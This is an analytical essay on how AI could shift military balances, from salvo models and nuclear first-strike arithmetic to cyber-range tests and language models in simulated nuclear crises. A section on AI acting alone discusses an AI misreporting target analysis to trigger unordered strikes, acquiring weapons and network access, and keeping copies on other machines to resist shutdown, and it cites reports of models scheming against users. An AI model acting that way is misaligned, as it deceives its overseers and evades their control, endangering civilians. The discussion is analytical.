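Germany's Me 262 jet had an advantage of about nine to one over the American P-51 in 1945, and the authors think no side is likely to do better against a capable opponent. If so, three times the numbers will always be enough to offset the advantage. The authors also estimate that a Chinese J-20, a modern fighter with a pilot, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. At those prices, 950 robotic fighters cost as much as 202 J-20s, so the force of 950 is also a third cheaper than a force of 300 J-20s.

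Numbers matter at least as much in the salvo equations as in the square law, which describes steady fire, because the smaller force's units must also make up for the difference in defensive power.

AI matters here because people are expensive and hard to replace. A robotic aircraft needs no life support or ejection seat, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. In the 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre noted that both sides in Ukraine used drones heavily, but that most of them had remote pilots and depended completely on a radio link. Jamming the link stops the drone. Software that could fly and aim the drone without the link would remove that weakness and let one operator launch many more drones.

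A small, cheap drone may lack the range to cross an ocean or a warhead powerful enough to disable a large ship, so the comparison works best for forces that are already close together.

### Advising a state and acting alone

All of this evidence concerns AI used by a state. The state supplies the satellites, missiles, bases and crews, and the software helps it use them. A Palantir executive quoted by International Business Times insisted that responsibility for strikes "always remains with the military organization".

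Good scouting and fast decisions don't help a side that has no weapons to launch. An AI acting for its own purposes would start with none, so it would first have to build them, buy them or take control of someone else's. It would also have to gain access to live sensor data and to the networks that carry launch orders, and for many weapons it would need people to fuel, load and repair them.

Giving bad advice might be easier for an AI than seizing control. An AI that ranks targets for a government could misreport its findings and so cause a strike the government would not otherwise have ordered. An enemy who had tampered with the software could cause a strike in the same way. Foreign Policy (2026) warns that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are open to hacking and manipulation, and that some have lied to and schemed against their own users in demonstrations.

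Human approval protects against this only if people have time to check. NDTV describes a goal of sorting 1,000 objects into friend and foe within an hour. One officer reviewing them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, too little to do much more than agree. A larger staff, or a second source of intelligence that the software does not control, would make the check more meaningful but would use up some of the time saved.

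A government can also remove a system it no longer trusts, though perhaps not quickly. Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Hours before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A News reports that he allowed six months for the change, and that the military kept using Claude in the meantime because it had come to depend on the model.

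An AI acting against the state that hosts it would have no such grace period if people discovered it, because it would depend on computers, electricity and network connections that others own and could switch off. Copies on other machines would make it harder to disable, much as extra ships do for a fleet, but each copy would also give its opponents another chance to detect it.

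## Whether a first strike could disarm a whole state

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a project with a modest lead could gain a decisive strategic advantage if its AI became good at improving AI, because it could pull far ahead before rivals had time to catch up. He compared this with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and might have been able to turn its monopoly into lasting dominance, though its leaders did not try. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would have fewer of the doubts and internal disagreements that restrain a human government.

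*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals in most conflicts, though their nuclear weapons would still deter the most extreme attacks on them. A "strategic monopoly" would also negate those weapons. It might come from sensors that reveal submarines, AI that pinpoints every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops any missiles the enemy has left. The paper classes a sudden cyberattack on critical infrastructure as subnuclear dominance, because the victim's nuclear weapons would remain usable.

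They say only that AI might make these weapons possible. They argue more generally that superintelligence would speed up all military research at once, so a state with sole control of it might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is more confident and expects the leader's military advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

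It is less clear what the leader would do with this advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists that as an open question, along with how intelligent the AI would have to be and whether it could win by persuasion instead of force. It also warns that advanced AI systems will probably have their own goals, so it may be a mistake for any state to plan on using them to dominate the world.

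### What a state has that a fleet lacks

A fleet is an unusually good target for a first strike. It has few ships, fights one battle at a time, and may have all its ships within reach of the attacker's missiles. If the attacker disables them, the battle ends before the enemy can build replacements. A state has thousands of targets, some of them on the other side of the world or under the sea. It can also replace its losses and fight on with weaker weapons, as Iran did for months after the strikes of February 2026.

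In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the US lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite unquestionable technological dominance over its enemies.

An attacker might not need to occupy a country, however, if he could remove its ability to strike back and then threaten it. Disarming a nuclear power is much harder than disarming a fleet. Cowden's fleet could stop 36 missiles, so if it struck first, it only had to disable a quarter of its enemy to be safe. No country can reliably stop that many nuclear missiles, and each one that arrives could destroy a city, so the attacker has to prevent almost every launch.

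As long as some of a state's weapons are likely to survive a first strike, its enemies' other advantages count for less. Winter-Levy said that the US and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. Lalwani named three ways to remove this protection: destroy the whole arsenal in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", cut the links that carry orders to it, or build defences that can stop the missiles.

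Deterrence also depends on who is attacking. Nuclear retaliation threatens a government's cities and people. An AI acting for itself might not care about either, although it would still need the power stations and computers that a nuclear war could destroy.

### Destroying every launcher

Suppose a state has n launchers and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability p. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that no launcher survives is pⁿ.

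| Chance of destroying each launcher | None of 10 survives | None of 100 survives | None of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it destroys 99 on average, but there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. The defender can cut the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 37% to 5% by tripling the number of launchers, without improving any of them.

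The chance of disarming the state depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that all 100 launchers wait for orders over a single command link, and the attacker has a 99% chance of cutting it. On average, one launcher can still fire, as before, but the chance that none can fire rises from 37% to 99%, because the launchers all fail together or not at all. Shared failures can ruin an attacker's whole salvo in Armstrong's model, but here they work against the defender.

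An otherwise hopeless attack can become plausible if the target's launchers share a weakness. An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has practically no chance of destroying them all. If he also has a 30% chance of cutting a link that they all need, he has at least a 30% chance of escaping retaliation. But if the attempt on the link fails, he faces all the launchers he hasn't destroyed by other means.

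The attacker's own methods can also fail against many launchers at once. Suppose his software gives him a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher if it works as he believes, but only 90% if the enemy has learned to fool it. If he thinks both cases equally likely, his chance of destroying all 100 launchers is about 45%, and he could not find out which case he is in by buying more missiles.

Nuclear states try to avoid depending on any single part of their command systems. According to Lalwani, the American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and mobile command posts. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation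 if its leadership had been wiped out. Cutting communications with London or Moscow might therefore not prevent retaliation.

### Missiles in known places

Some launchers rely on strength instead of concealment. A missile silo, for example, is a reinforced underground shaft whose position the enemy usually knows. Silos were safe for decades because missiles weren't accurate enough to hit them.

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that this protection is disappearing. *Counterforce* means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Their policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that the chance of an American submarine warhead destroying a hardened silo has risen from about 9% in 1985 to about 90% now. They conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate an arsenal of as many as 200 silos.

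If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attacker needed 49 warheads for a 99% chance of destroying one silo at the 1985 rate, and needs two at the present rate. For 200 silos, that is 9,800 warheads then and 400 now. But two warheads per silo would destroy all 200 only 13% of the time. Three per silo would do it 82% of the time, and four 98%. The improvement in accuracy is therefore as important as Lieber and Press say, though the attacker needs several times as many warheads as silos to be confident of destroying them all.

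The brief says the most powerful countries should still be able to protect their weapons, while weaker ones with small arsenals will struggle. It also warns that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be dangerous, because they would leave fewer targets for an attacker to destroy.

### Missiles that move

A state can make its missiles harder to find by putting them on trucks. Lieber and Press note that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, and that the US now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors for finding such missiles. AI could help analyze the data from these systems faster.

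An attacker who knows roughly where a launcher is can bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, so even a small reduction in uncertainty is valuable. If the launcher can drive in any direction, halving the time since the last sighting cuts that area to a quarter. The defender can restore the original area by driving twice as fast. Winter-Levy recommends this and other simple countermeasures, including netting over roads and decoy vehicles. None of them requires AI as good as the attacker's.

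Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, examined China's DF-31 missiles and a radar satellite system the US was then planning. He concluded that the missiles might not survive a nuclear attack, given the size of the American arsenal, but that fairly simple countermeasures could prevent the satellites from tracking them persistently. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that later studies have vastly underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they assume the defender operates its missiles less well than it could.

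Both results apply to launchers out on the road, but in peacetime many stay in their garrisons. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, therefore thinks a strike "out of the blue" would be the most feasible. Most of a country's weapons would be in silos, garrisons, ports and airfields that the attacker already knows, leaving only a handful of submarines to find. As at sea, surprise helps the attacker more than a large improvement in its weapons would. A government can reduce the risk by keeping some launchers dispersed at all times.

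### Submarines

Missile submarines are much harder to find than truck-mounted launchers, but there are far fewer of them. If a country has five submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, the attacker destroys all five 59% of the time. With the same chance against each of 100 launchers, the attacker would almost never destroy them all. A submarine force therefore depends almost entirely on concealment for protection, though a single submarine that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

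Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies listen for submarines, which is hard because submarines are quiet and the ocean is noisy. Even so, according to the Belfer Center brief, the US at times during the Cold War trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Winter-Levy explains that Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. He adds that the American advantage never enabled a first strike that would disarm the Soviet Union.

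In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason for thinking American missile submarines had become vulnerable. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), however, warns that new sensors and data analysis may expose both submarines and mobile missiles, so that states could no longer be sure of responding to a nuclear attack.

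Researchers still disagree. In a more recent paper, *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez reviewed the technologies that might reveal submarines and found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens without transmitting, could improve detection. Sanchez calls these advances evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

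Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. He suggests that large satellite constellations could find submarines with radar, which sometimes detects their surface wakes, and with lasers, which can reach depths of 200 metres in clear weather. The satellites would show a submarine's position only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it. Such drones cannot yet operate well enough without human control. Pimpale expects AI research to improve them, while Winter-Levy stresses that most have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing themselves.

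Pimpale forecasts what a country could build if AI made engineering much cheaper, so he and Sanchez disagree partly about how fast technology will advance. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at about the same time. A drone network that tracked four out of five would still leave up to 200 warheads at sea.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. Suppose an attacker can reliably stop 20 missiles, and his enemy has 100 launchers with one missile each. If the enemy fires first, 80 missiles get through. If the attacker strikes first and destroys each launcher with probability 0.9, an average of ten survive. The chance that more than 20 survive is below 1%, so the defence would almost certainly stop all the remaining missiles.

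The target can respond by building more launchers. With 400, about 40 would survive the same strike, and some of their missiles would almost certainly get past the defence.

China had roughly two dozen intercontinental missiles at the end of the Cold War and about eight dozen by 2021, when analysts also identified hundreds of new Chinese silos under construction. Wieninger (2025), in *China's Nuclear Rise*, thinks the growth in missiles probably reflected a fear that American defences would otherwise stop China from retaliating. Wieninger notes that an American plan of 1999 was meant to stop up to 20 missiles, about as many as China then had that could reach the US.

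Lieber and Press wrote in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023) that China was on course to go from about 350 to 700 deliverable warheads within a few years, and that the Pentagon expected at least 1,500 by 2035.

Real defences are also less reliable than the one in the example. They have less than 30 minutes to track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and tell warheads from decoys, which usually cost far less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the US might spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons that approach underwater, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

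Pimpale thinks AI could reverse these economics by the mid-2030s. AI could do much of the engineering and paperwork that make military hardware expensive, and he suggests that costs might fall tenfold for the country in the lead. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. If interceptors cost only $100,000, defence would be cheaper than attack.

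That would be a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would lower the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and the defender would still have to pay for interceptors that miss or chase decoys.

Even a tenfold cost reduction looks difficult on Pimpale's own figures for two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research, development and administration make up between half and 70% of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut spending on production, materials and parts by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper too. For example, a device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its components may be worth only a few thousand.

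### Firing before the strike arrives

Under *launch on warning*, a state fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before they can be hit, much like Filipoff's last-ditch salvo at sea. Even a highly accurate warhead would then destroy an empty silo. The policy suits silos especially well because they can fire quickly and their communications are hard to disrupt.

As in the race between fleets, the outcome depends on whether the target's decision time is shorter than the missiles' flight time. Land-based missiles take just under half an hour to travel between the US and Russia or China. Pimpale notes that a submarine could fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. A government that needs 15 minutes to detect an attack, decide and launch can respond in time to the land-based missiles but not to the submarine's.

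A submarine cannot be within 2,000 kilometres of every target in a large country. Hitting nearby silos after ten minutes may alert crews farther inland who still have time to fire. To make all the warheads arrive together, the attacker has to launch some earlier, which gives the defender more warning.

### How much uncertainty is enough to deter

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese strategist Wu Riqiang modelled how well China could have retaliated after a first strike by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the US in 2000 and 2010. He found that retaliation was far from assured in all three cases. Neither country attacked, and he infers that China's leaders set a very low standard for an effective deterrent.

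Wu's earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, explains that China relied on "first strike uncertainty", which means preventing an enemy from being confident that a disarming strike would succeed completely. A little uncertainty may not be enough. Wu points out that the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China in 1969, and that the two superpowers began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only after it deployed a new missile in the 1970s.

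Wu's results weaken the claim that a vulnerable arsenal makes an attack more likely, though a few decades without a war cannot show how close anyone came to starting one. The results also concern arsenals that existed before modern AI. In a talk, Wu (2019) judged it highly unlikely that the US could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity.

An attacker may also accept partial success. *Damage limitation* means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible to reduce the harm they can do, and Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe it as fundamentally different from deterrence. Suppose a strike destroys 90 of 100 launchers. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists would call that a failure because ten nuclear weapons would still devastate the attacker's country. American policy has long reflected the opposing view that losing two cities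 is very different from losing 20.

If the second view is right, an AI lead could matter well before it makes a splendid first strike possible. A government that expected to lose two cities instead of 20 might make more credible threats, and its rival might give way. That would be a serious bargaining advantage, but far short of complete domination, because the rival could still do terrible damage if its survival were at stake.

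### Cyberattack as a kind of salvo

A cyberattack could reach power stations, banks and military networks across a whole country at once, without needing a separate missile for each target. The parts of such an attack correspond fairly closely to the terms of the salvo model.

| Salvo model | Attack on a fleet | Cyberattack on a country |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Finding and identifying the ships | Understanding the networks and preparing access to them |
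| Striking power | Well-aimed missiles in one salvo | Systems the attacker can disrupt at once |
| Arrival as a pulse | Missiles arrive close together | Effects start together, before victims can warn one another |
| Defensive power | Interceptors and decoys | Patching, monitoring and separate networks |
| Alertness | Crews ready to use their defences | Staff ready to notice and isolate an intrusion |
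| Staying power | Hits a ship can take | Backups, manual controls and fast recovery |

A software patch can remove a weakness months before an attack, on every computer that installs it, even if the defender never learns that anyone planned to use the weakness. Naval combat has no good equivalent, since an interceptor stops one missile after launch. An attacker who relies on such weaknesses therefore can't count his weapons as reliably as a captain counts missiles.

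Using the same software everywhere makes a country easier to attack all at once, but also easier to repair. Suppose an attacker needs to disrupt 20 systems together, and his access to each has a 95% chance of still working on the day. If the systems are independent, he can reach all 20 only 36% of the time. If they all share one weakness, the chance rises to 95%, but a single patch could shut him out of every system.

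A disabled ship stays out of the battle, but a network may come back within hours if its operators have clean backups, or stay down for weeks if they don't. The attacker therefore has to estimate how long the effect will last as well as how many systems it will reach.

### What the 2026 cyber tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to take over in many steps. One, The Last Ones, represents a company's network and takes 32 steps. Another, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system and takes seven.

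In an early test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of The Last Ones and finished it in three of ten attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished it in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and no model had yet completed Cooling Tower. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

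These results show that AI can carry out long attacks on a simulated network by itself and is improving quickly. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen to a country. The institute gave the models explicit instructions and initial access to the network, whereas a real attacker has to find a way in. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely, since six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

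A national attack would also have to succeed in many places at once. If a model had a 60% chance against each of ten independent networks, it would take over all ten only 0.6% of the time. If it could try each network three times without alerting anyone, that would rise to 52%. The institute's success rates alone are therefore weak evidence of how a simultaneous attack would go, because the outcome depends heavily on whether the defenders notice a failed attempt.

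*When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026), a UK government article, makes a similar point about defence, warning that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real systems. The same models can also help defenders. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using them to look for faults in a test version of its own research platform, and fixed several real ones.

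### Whether a temporary effect is enough

Nuclear command networks are probably among a state's best-protected networks. Winter-Levy gives two further reasons to doubt that a cyberattack could reliably disable one. First, the attacker would probably need access to the network for a long time beforehand, which risks discovery. Second, the attacker cannot rehearse on the real network, because the rehearsal might look like the start of a nuclear attack. It has to practise on a model instead, and the model's accuracy depends on how much the attacker knows about a very secret system.

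A cyberattack's effect needn't last, because delaying retaliation may give the attacker time to destroy the weapons by other means. How much the delay helps depends on how long the remaining strikes take. If operators take six hours on average to restore a command network, with a constant chance of success in each hour, the chance that the network is still down is 92% after half an hour, 37% after six hours, and 2% after a day.

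A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so even a brief communications failure could prevent the defender from launching on warning and leave its missiles in their silos when the warheads arrive. Such a failure would help the attacker much less against submarines it has yet to find, since the search could take days. A British submarine commander who lost contact with London might also conclude that the country had been destroyed and open the prime minister's sealed letter of instructions.

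A cyberattack is therefore most dangerous as one part of a larger strike against weapons in known places. But the attacker would be relying on several untested operations to work together. If a strike depended on a cyberattack, an attack on submarines and a missile defence, and each had an independent 90% chance of success, the whole plan would have a 73% chance of working.

### A lead that arrives too fast to answer

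Most of the countermeasures described here take time. Silos and submarines take years to build, and even decoys and netting help only if the defender knows they are needed. Winter-Levy compares how fast an AI lead turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. If the advantage develops faster than those states adapt, there is a period in which a first strike might work.

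A rival would see a state installing thousands of new interceptors or a network of ocean sensors, and could respond before the work was finished. A breakthrough in analysing data that the state already collects might leave no visible sign. Pimpale's case depends mainly on building large physical systems, so the defender would get more warning than it would of a sudden improvement in software.

Even then, a leader would have to trust the software. Lalwani imagines officials telling an American president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president could not test the claim without attacking, and would be staking American cities on the AI having identified every decoy.

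## How a first-strike advantage affects crises

A government that does not want a war may still strike first if it thinks its rival is about to. The rival may have the same fear, partly because it can see why the first government might strike. A first-strike advantage can therefore cause a war that neither side wants, even if a disarming strike is less likely to work than both sides believe.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compares this to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would rather let him, but each may shoot for fear that the other will.

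### When fear makes attacking the better choice

Suppose that peace is worth 1 to a state. Striking first is worth w, a clash in which both strike at once is worth m, and being struck first is worth l. If p is the chance that the enemy attacks:

Value of attacking = (1 − p)w + pm

Value of waiting = (1 − p) + pl

Attacking is better if the first value is larger than the second, which means:

p(m − l) > (1 − p)(1 − w)

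p > (1 − w) / ((1 − w) + (m − l))

The state loses 1 − w by attacking an enemy who would have kept the peace, and m − l by waiting for an enemy who then attacks. Schelling gives an equivalent formula in a footnote. In his main example, a clash is worth 0 and being struck is worth −w, so the threshold is 1 − w.

If m is 0.3, l is 0 and w is 0.8, the state should attack once it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 40%. If w rises to 0.95, the threshold falls to 14%, even though the state still prefers peace to a successful surprise attack. If w reaches 1, the threshold falls to zero.

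Weapons that can survive a first strike raise the threshold. The last three rows of the table use invented values to show how.

| Case | w | m | l | Fear of attack needed to make striking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' forces are vulnerable | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 40% |
| Both sides' forces are very vulnerable | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0 | 14% |
| Only the enemy's forces can survive a strike | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 63% |
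| Only the state's own forces can survive a strike | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Both sides' forces can survive a strike | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 83% |

A state that protects its missiles, so that it can still retaliate after an attack, makes both sides less likely to strike first. The enemy gains less by attacking, and the state can wait because being struck would be less disastrous.

Schelling concluded that a state may even gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or by visibly reducing its own ability to achieve surprise. He compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Discussing limits on missile numbers, Schelling noted that concern about surprise attack can also reverse the usual answers about disarmament. The important number is how many missiles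 would survive an attack, which is also why Lieber and Press warned against further cuts.

Hughes measured a warship's worth by how much ordnance it delivers accurately before it is out of action, and compared this with the nuclear exchange models of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency used those models to look for stable deterrence by avoiding weapons that deliver a large payload for their cost but are vulnerable to a first strike. A wooden boat with eight missiles and a staying power of one hit has the same weakness. It is dangerous only if it fires first, so its own side has a reason to hurry and the enemy has a reason to hit it early.

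The comparison is limited because Hughes models fleets that are already at war. Instability in his model concerns whether the stronger side wins, while Schelling asks whether the fighting starts at all.

### Whether fear feeds on itself

Schelling tried to model the intuition that fear builds up in a spiral, as each side worries about the other's worry. In his model, this doesn't happen if both sides calculate coolly and know the basic risks.

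In his main example w is 0.5, so the threshold is 50%. Each side also has a fixed chance of attacking by mistake or through irrationality. If that chance is 20% for each, neither side decides to attack, and the total risk of war stays at 36%. If one side's chance rises to just below 50%, the total risk rises to about 60%. Just above 50%, the total risk jumps to 100%, because the other side strikes to protect itself and the first side, expecting this, strikes too.

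A spiral can still develop if fear makes mistakes more likely. Schelling's most realistic case is an imperfect warning system, which can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. When the danger seems greater, a government accepts weaker evidence of an attack, which means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. Its enemy then faces a higher risk of a mistaken strike and may accept weaker evidence too. Depending on the model's parameter values, these adjustments either settle down or keep escalating.

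### Why short decision times are dangerous

Suppose a warning system detects 90% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of peaceful days. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 1,000, an alarm raises that chance to 8%, below both thresholds worked out earlier. In a crisis, when the chance is one in 100, the same alarm raises it to 48%, above both thresholds.

If a second, independent system of the same quality detected nothing, the chance that an attack was under way would fall back from 48% to 8%. Waiting a few minutes for this check may avoid a war, but a government that has to launch before any missiles arrive may not have time to wait.

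People can also consider things that a sensor can't detect, such as whether an attack makes political sense, but they need time for this too. Schelling points out that a quick decision in a crisis may depend on who is present and which studies they have finished. If leaders delegate a decision to save time, the person who makes it may choose differently than the leaders would have.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have promised in varying terms to leave any decision about nuclear use to people. These promises don't specify how long those people will have to decide or whether they will have any source of information besides the software. AI could give leaders more time by analysing warnings faster, but the extra time disappears if both sides use the same speed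 to prepare faster strikes.

### Acting before a rival's AI is ready

A state that expects its rival to gain a disarming capability next year may have a motive to attack now, even if it is currently safe, because this may be its last chance to stop the rival from gaining it. The expectation alone creates this motive, so the state may attack even if the capability would never have worked.

The more a state would lose by acting, the more strongly it must expect the rival's project to succeed before acting makes sense. Suppose peace is worth 1 and living under a rival with such a capability is worth 0.2. A war that is certain to stop the project but leaves the state with only 0.3 makes sense if the project's chance of success is above 88%. Covert sabotage that halves that chance but reduces the value of either outcome by 0.1 makes sense above 25%, so a frightened state will consider sabotage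 long before it considers war.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sought sole control would expect its rivals to interfere covertly with the training of its models and, if that failed, to attack its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position, and want them to make it more stable by clarifying which actions would bring which responses and by building data centres away from cities.

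The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A missile submarine can retaliate after an attack, when nobody doubts that the attack took place. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its AI, so the saboteur must know how close the project is, even though a software breakthrough may leave no visible sign. Like someone relying on a warning system, but with less evidence, the saboteur may act too late if he waits for proof, or attack a harmless project if he acts on weak evidence.

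The damage may also be temporary. Copies of a model can survive on other machines, and the researchers still know how they built it. If each act of sabotage delays the project by only six months, the saboteur has to keep repeating it against a more alert victim.

A threat to attack data centres may not be credible against a nuclear power, because carrying it out could start the war it was meant to prevent. Covert cyberattacks are more believable but harder to use as a threat, because a state that reveals how it would disrupt a rival's computers gives the rival a chance to fix the weakness. The leading state can also respond by hiding its work, spreading it out or moving faster, and each of these would make its rivals more afraid.

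Even so, sabotage gives a frightened state an option short of war, and any delay it causes could leave time to negotiate. The proposal is most plausible against a large, visible project that takes years and least plausible against a sudden breakthrough, which a rival has most reason to fear.

### Language models in simulated crises

If governments ask language models for advice during a crisis, the answers could affect how threatened those governments feel and which responses they consider. Researchers have tested this by giving models the role of leaders or advisers in invented crises.

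In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary countries. The options ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model worked out the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed some escalation at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. These models are now far out of date.

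For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne ran 21 games between three newer AI models, with 329 turns in all. Each model played 14 games. In each game, two models played fictional nuclear powers and chose their moves at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced an intention, which did not have to match its move. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

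| Model | Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2 changed most under time pressure, reaching the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

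Payne counts everything above a certain point on the scale as "nuclear use", including some threats against cities, so the figures may overstate how often the models used a weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to represent an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those cases and multiple tactical nuclear strikes in the other.

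The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that escalated more gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In Schelling's terms, a successful attack was worth at least as much as peace, so even a player with no fear of being attacked had a reason to attack. In one scenario, both players were also told that whoever struck first would probably survive, while whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in that scenario. A model that struck first there may have been following the premise it was given, which it might not have come up with on its own.

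The games also cannot isolate the effect of deadlines, because the scenarios with deadlines had different stakes, such as the survival of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the effects of deadlines and stakes are hard to separate.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) removed fear as a factor by having nine language models each advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Each model faced three situations in four languages, 30 times each.

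Five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition. GPT-5.2 launched at least 93% of the time, even when its side was winning comfortably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often, and its decision depended on the language. When its side was winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which the model had to reason. The model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The strategic situation was identical, so this is good evidence that an apparently irrelevant instruction can change the model's advice.

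Jensen and colleagues got much more cautious answers by asking language models for advice in realistic scenarios instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

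GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It almost always launched in Touchent's game and almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, while its behavior in Payne's games depended heavily on the deadline. A government therefore cannot use any of these rates to predict how often the model would recommend a strike in a real crisis. A deployed system would also have different instructions, data and tools, and officials could question its answers.

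The experiments are better evidence of inconsistency. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model's answers were the same in all five runs for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, its recommendation was a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. An official who asked only once would not know that another run might produce the opposite advice.

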